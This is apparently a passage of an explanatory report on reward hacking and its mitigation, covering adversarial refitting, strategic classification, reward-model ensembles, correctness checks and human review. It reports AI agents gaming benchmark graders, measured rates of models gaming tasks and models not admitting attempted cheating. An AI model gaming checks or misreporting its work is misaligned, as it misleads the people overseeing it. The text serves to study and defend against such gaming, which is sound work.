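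The repair needs no new human labels. Each bad response goes into the training data as the loser of a comparison with an ordinary response, and the classifier then trains again from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. A generator trained against the repaired classifier kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary classifier. In a simulated test, the generator's best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was more leeway to stop training late. The classifier's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, which is further evidence that held-out accuracy is a poor measure of resistance to gaming.

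The method tripled computing time, from 224 to 672 hours on one type of processor. Adding more than about 1,000 bad responses made the final generator worse, probably because those responses resembled one another. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method also misses any fault the two classifiers share.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) test how well such training carries over to other attacks. They trained reward models and search engines' ranking models on several kinds of altered text, including misspellings, swapped words and inserted sentences, and penalised any alteration that raised the score. Training on one kind often failed to protect against the others. Training on several kinds together worked better, sometimes even against an attack that one of the methods targeted directly. It also reduced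 gaming when they optimised language models against the resulting classifiers. They warn that a weak attack makes any of these classifiers look robust, so they allowed up to 512 rounds of edits with 256 candidates in each.

The attacker's discoveries can also be used without retraining the original classifier. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained an "auditor" to recognise gaming from the frozen reward model's internal activity and reduced the reward for suspicious responses. This keeps the reward model fixed, but the auditor is another learned classifier, and a generator that trains against it for long enough may learn to game it too.

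### Anticipating the response

Refitting reacts to gaming after it has happened. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, ask which classifier to choose in advance if everyone will respond to it. In their example, a school selects pupils by the number of books at home, which is a good predictor of success until parents learn of the rule and buy books that no one reads.

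The game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier *f* that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). Contestant starts with features *x*, may change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and receives *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Contestant therefore changes *x* only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and *c*(*x*, *y*) is less than 2, the difference between the two outcomes. Jury's payoff is the probability that *f*(*y*) is the correct decision for the original *x*.

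Suppose good pupils come from homes with more than 100 books, each book costs 0.02, and parents will buy up to 99 books to get their child into a school. If the school requires 101 books, every home that starts with at least two can qualify. If it requires 200, only homes that already had more than 100 can qualify, so every decision is correct.

Refitting would not find that rule. The school would see that most families with exactly 101 books had bought some to qualify, and would raise the requirement to 102, then 103, and so on. If families are spread evenly by number of books, the process stops at about 150, because half the families who buy up to the requirement are then good ones and raising it further no longer looks like an improvement. Families that started with 51 to 100 books still get in.

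In this game, the cost of changing a feature matters more than how well the feature predicts quality. Hardt and colleagues prove this for costs of the form *c*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, *g*(*y*) − *g*(*x*)), where *g*(*x*) is the cost of being in state *x*. Two applicants with the same *g* can reach the same states at the same cost, so any published rule will accept both or reject both. The best rule is therefore to require a minimum value of *g*, and labelled examples are needed only to set that minimum. If each feature has a fixed cost per unit of change, its weight should be proportional to that cost, so a feature that costs nothing to change should get no weight.

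For a quality classifier, this supports the earlier test of multiplying each weight by how far the generator can easily move the feature. Difficulty here means the number of draws that best-of-n needs to find the feature, or the KL divergence that training needs to produce it. Padding is easy by either measure. A citation that a separate check has matched to its claim is hard to produce for a generator that can't read sources.

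Real cost functions are harder to write down. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general cost functions, even closely approximating the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. An approximate cost function can still be useful. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier once there was a modest amount of gaming, even when the assumed costs were substantially wrong.

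The game also differs from optimising a generator because Jury wants to judge the original *x*, so every change counts as gaming. A designer wants the final output to be good and welcomes any change that improves it. The 200-book rule makes a deserving family with 150 books buy 50 more just to qualify, and a classifier built on the same principle could push a generator towards features that are hard to produce but don't improve the output. The features worth rewarding are those that are hard to produce without making the output better.

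Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the classifier secret, as credit-scoring companies often do, is "not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. Transparency is also desirable in public decisions, and regulation sometimes requires it. They accept that in some cases analysis may show secrecy to be necessary for good performance.

Keeping the classifier secret offers almost no protection against a generator in training. Best-of-n and evolutionary search can game a classifier without access to its weights, because every score they receive gives some information about what it rewards. Secrecy is useful only for a measure whose scores never influence the generator, either through training or through someone repeatedly choosing the checkpoint that scores best on it.

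## Adding other classifiers and checks of correctness

Besides refitting one classifier during the run, an engineer can score each output with several classifiers, called an ensemble, in the hope that outputs that fool one won't fool the rest. The classifiers in an ensemble often learn from the same examples and differ only in random seed, which sets some of their starting weights and the order of the training data.

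### Combining the scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine several scores into one: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, so that disagreement lowers the score. The example below uses made-up scores and λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in the paper's best-of-n experiments.

| Answer | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
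|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ordinary | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad, with triple spaces | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Bad, with padding | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.47 |
| Excellent, unusual | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.92 |

Only classifier 1 rewards triple spaces. Its score is high enough that the mean still ranks the answer with triple spaces above the good one, while the other two rules rank it last.

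All three classifiers reward padding because they learned from the same comparisons, in which the judges tended to pick longer answers. The padded answer ranks first under every rule. A disagreement penalty can't help here because the classifiers hardly disagree.

The last row shows the drawback of caution. The excellent answer is unlike the training examples, so the classifiers disagree about it, and both cautious rules rank it below the ordinary one.

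Taking the minimum also works only if the classifiers' scores are on a common scale, but training on comparisons determines only the differences between a classifier's scores. If classifiers 2 and 3 both scored every answer ten points higher, the minimum would always be classifier 1's score, and the answer with triple spaces would win. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

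Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula. If *r* is the uncertain score and β is the weight on the KL penalty, the cautious score is

−β log(average of e^(−*r*/β))

This approaches the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is close to zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance. A λ of 0.5 therefore corresponds to β = 1, and at β = 0.1 the matching λ would be 5. The weaker the KL penalty, the more cautious the ensemble should be. But the formula assumes that the spread of scores reflects the uncertainty, and it doesn't for the padded answer.

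### What ensembles have achieved

Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. The model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. In one version of the data, they flipped a quarter of the labels because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. They then trained five classifiers of 44 million parameters each and drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt.

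In best-of-n, the ensembles raised final true quality over the average single classifier by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Quality still fell eventually when the ensemble used the mean score and the labels were noisy, but it did not fall with the minimum score or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the fall, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single classifier needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality considerably.

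This was probably an easy test, because labels flipped at random don't favour any particular feature. Human judges share habits, such as favouring length, that every member of an ensemble can learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their classifiers on human-labelled data. They pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch, changing only the seed, then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 classifiers for each task and model size. Held-out accuracy barely varied among the 25, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on two of the three tasks, classifiers from different pretraining runs chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. Classifiers from the same pretraining run agreed more often and scored each other's winners too highly.

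An ensemble of five classifiers from five pretraining runs resisted gaming better than an ensemble of five from one run, and both did better than a single classifier. Taking the minimum of the classifiers' scores did worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation, so Coste and colleagues' success with the minimum may not carry over to human labels.

None of the ensembles completely prevented gaming. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual consistency, and too wordy when it was for general quality. A chat model trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts. In each case, all the members of the ensemble made similar errors.

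Few engineers can afford five pretraining runs. Starting from models that different organisations pretrained is a practical substitute, though it doesn't remove faults in the shared preference data. For feature-based classifiers, varying the feature map matters more than varying the seed, because ten classifiers that use the same eight numbers will all miss anything those numbers don't measure.

Many later papers reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers did about as well as three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys other ways to do this, such as training small add-ons to a shared model or averaging several models' weights into one. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest caution, because members that share most of their weights are likely to share their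 errors too.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also reduces the reward where human annotators disagreed. This cut gaming by 93.6%, but the tests used simple grid worlds, so the result is weak evidence about language models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) is more useful. It reports that nobody can estimate the risk from errors that all members of an ensemble share without information from outside the ensemble.

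### Checks of correctness

A check of correctness is one source of outside information. Tests run a program on chosen inputs, a proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, and an exact-answer check compares a final answer with a known one. None of these checks is trained on the preference data, so none has that data's biases.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a simple rule for what a check adds when an answer has to pass it. Passing multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by

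(chance that a correct answer passes) / (chance that a wrong answer passes)

Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time, and a check passes 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. A correct answer is then 19 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. The odds that an answer is correct rise from 1:4 before the check to 19:4 after it passes, so 83% of passing answers are correct. A second check of the same strength raises that to 99%, but only if its errors are independent of the first check's. If it passes the same wrong answers, the figure stays at about 83%.

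An engineer can combine a correctness check with a classifier by adding points when the output is correct or by requiring the output to be correct. Suppose the classifier's scores run from 0 to 4.

| Rule | Correct but plain, scored 1 | Wrong but polished, scored 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 point if correct | 2 | 4 |
| Add 5 points if correct | 6 | 4 |
| Count the score only if correct | 1 | 0 |

A bonus for correct answers guarantees that they rank above incorrect ones only if it is larger than the difference between the classifier's highest and lowest possible scores. Many neural classifiers have no such limits, so the engineer has to limit the scores to a fixed range before adding the bonus.

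With a large enough bonus, the two approaches differ only when the generator finds no correct answer. The bonus leaves wrong answers with scores from 0 to 4, so optimisation can still make them more polished. The condition gives them all zero, which removes that incentive but leaves the generator nothing to learn from.

*A-RSI* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive reward by training models to answer questions about images. Programs generated both the questions and their answers. A correct answer earned 1, using the required format added a small bonus, and not finishing properly subtracted a small penalty. The bonus and penalty together came to less than 1, so a correct answer always scored higher than a wrong one.

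To confirm this, they made seven versions of a response to each of 1,000 training tasks and scored them with the real reward code. On all 1,000 tasks, the correct answer scored higher than the incorrect one, but putting a wrong answer in the required format also raised its reward.

The second result matters even though the bonus is small, because the standard version of this kind of training divides the differences in reward between attempts at the same task by the group's standard deviation. If eight attempts are all wrong and four of them earn a format bonus of 0.1, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Four correct and four wrong answers, all formatted alike, would get the same advantages. On tasks the generator can't yet solve, the format bonus alone therefore determines the direction of training.

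A format bonus does little harm there, because a response can receive it only once. A learned quality score in the same place would be open to every kind of gaming described so far. Giving the score only to correct answers avoids the problem.

Accuracy on an exact-answer check can also rise because more responses finish within the length limit. Liu and colleagues' model gained 4.08 points over the original when responses could be up to 4,096 tokens long, but only 3.25 when the limit was 8,192, so part of the gain came from finishing in time. Training on fresh tasks also led continued training on the old ones by 2.05 points overall, but the questions that both models finished contributed a loss of 0.60 points to that difference. Anyone judging a reported gain in accuracy should therefore check how many more responses finished.

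### When the reference answer is wrong

In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) could not compute their reference answers, whereas Liu and colleagues could. They had a language model write new maths problems, each with an intended answer, and had a smaller model attempt each problem 16 times. They scored a problem's quality as one minus the share of attempts that matched the intended answer, or as zero if that share was below 10% or above 90%.

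The score was meant to favour problems that are hard but solvable. However, a problem whose intended answer is wrong also gets few matches. If two of the 16 attempts happen to reach the same wrong answer, the problem gets 0.875, the highest possible score.

Havrilla and colleagues compared the intended answers with those of a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The higher a problem's quality score, the less often the two answers agreed. Some of these disagreements may be due to Gemini's errors, since they occurred on hard problems, but the trend was strong.

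Invalid problems that scored highly did the most damage when the score guided generation. Two of the four methods kept the highest-scoring problems and generated variations on them, so an invalid problem tended to produce more invalid problems. The simplest method, which varied only the original problems, worked best. It raised the smaller model's accuracy on a standard test from 38% to 47%, compared with 44% for a method that varied high-scoring problems while also seeking variety. Invalid problems may not explain the whole gap, because the simplest method also produced more usable problems.

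When Havrilla and colleagues instead used the score to choose among problems that the simplest method had already generated, training on higher-scoring problems gave better results, by more than 2.5 points in one comparison. The score was useful for selecting problems even though it was harmful as a target for generating them. Generating new problems only from those on which the stronger model agrees with the intended answer would probably remove much of the harm.

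### Checks can be gamed too

Aksu's rule assumes that wrong answers pass at a fixed rate. Optimising against the check raises that rate because it favours wrong answers that pass. In the earlier example, if half of all wrong answers passed instead of 5%, only 32% of the passing answers would be correct.

Liu and colleagues found a small weakness of this sort in their own answer checker. It misgraded 220 of 16,000 constructed tests, all on multiple-choice questions. A stricter version made no errors on the same tests, and it changed only one score among 16,000 real responses from training, so the model had hardly exploited the weakness.

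The most striking evidence concerns programs that grade AI agents' tasks, and its rates don't transfer to feature-based classifiers. In April 2026, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reported scores of about 100% on six of eight leading agent benchmarks without solving a single task (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). The group's paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports that an automated auditor got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws.

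The auditor was looking for flaws, so these scores show what is possible rather than what models ordinarily do. Wang and colleagues also alternated attacks with repairs. On four benchmarks with mostly sound designs, this cut the share of gameable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on two of them the share reached zero within three rounds. A stronger attacker might still find more flaws.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published figures on how often AI models game their tasks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task 0.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The low figures show that gaming a grader isn't inevitable for a capable model. But even low rates matter, because agents meet opportunities to game a task many times a day, as Gray Swan points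 out in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If the 0.8% rate applied independently to each opportunity, an agent would have a 55% chance of gaming at least once in 100 opportunities.

Adding more checks of the same kind may not help much. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tried several ways of detecting gaming on programming tasks and compared them with human review. Extra tests hidden from the agent improved detection only slightly. A language model judge worked very well, but only in unambiguous cases.

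### Human review of a sample

People still have to settle the ambiguous cases. Asking the model whether it cheated can't replace their judgment, because UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found that models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating.

Reviewers need a random sample of the generator's current outputs to estimate their average quality. To find faults, they should also read the outputs most likely to contain them, such as the highest scorers, those on which the classifiers disagree, and those that pass the check but that a judge model flags as suspicious. The engineer should keep the two samples separate, because including the second in the estimate would make average quality look worse than it is.

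Disagreement between classifiers can't replace random sampling, because a flaw that all the classifiers share produces no disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which using ensemble disagreement to choose new examples to label did no better than choosing them at random.

The engineer should choose the random sample before anyone sees a result. When Liu and colleagues audited their reference answers, they drew 200 tasks from each of five groups and fixed the list before recomputing the answers by independent methods. All 1,000 recomputed answers matched the reference answers. When a random sample of *n* items contains no faults, the true fault rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which here means below roughly 0.3% for the kinds of task they sampled.

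The review results have to stay out of optimisation, including the choice of checkpoint. If reviewers find a fault and the engineer refits the classifier on their labels, those prompts become training data, and judging the repaired classifier requires new prompts. It is simplest to set aside several batches of prompts at the start and use each for one decision. Reviewers should work blind, as in the trial run, and someone other than the person tuning the run should hold the results.

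The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on how often reviewers agree. About 100 perfectly reliable comparisons would measure the new generator's win rate against the old one to within 10 percentage points. Real reviewers make mistakes, which pull the observed win rate towards 50%. If two reviewers agree on a fraction *A* of comparisons, and their mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, the same precision takes 1/(2*A* − 1) times as many comparisons. At the 60–75% agreement that Coste and colleagues cite, the review would need between 200 and 500 comparisons, which would take 17 to 42 hours at five minutes each.

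Checking for rare faults takes far longer. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a fault affects fewer than one output in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean outputs, or 250 hours at the same pace. A judge model can reduce the work by screening outputs first, as long as people also read a random sample of the outputs it clears to find faults it missed.
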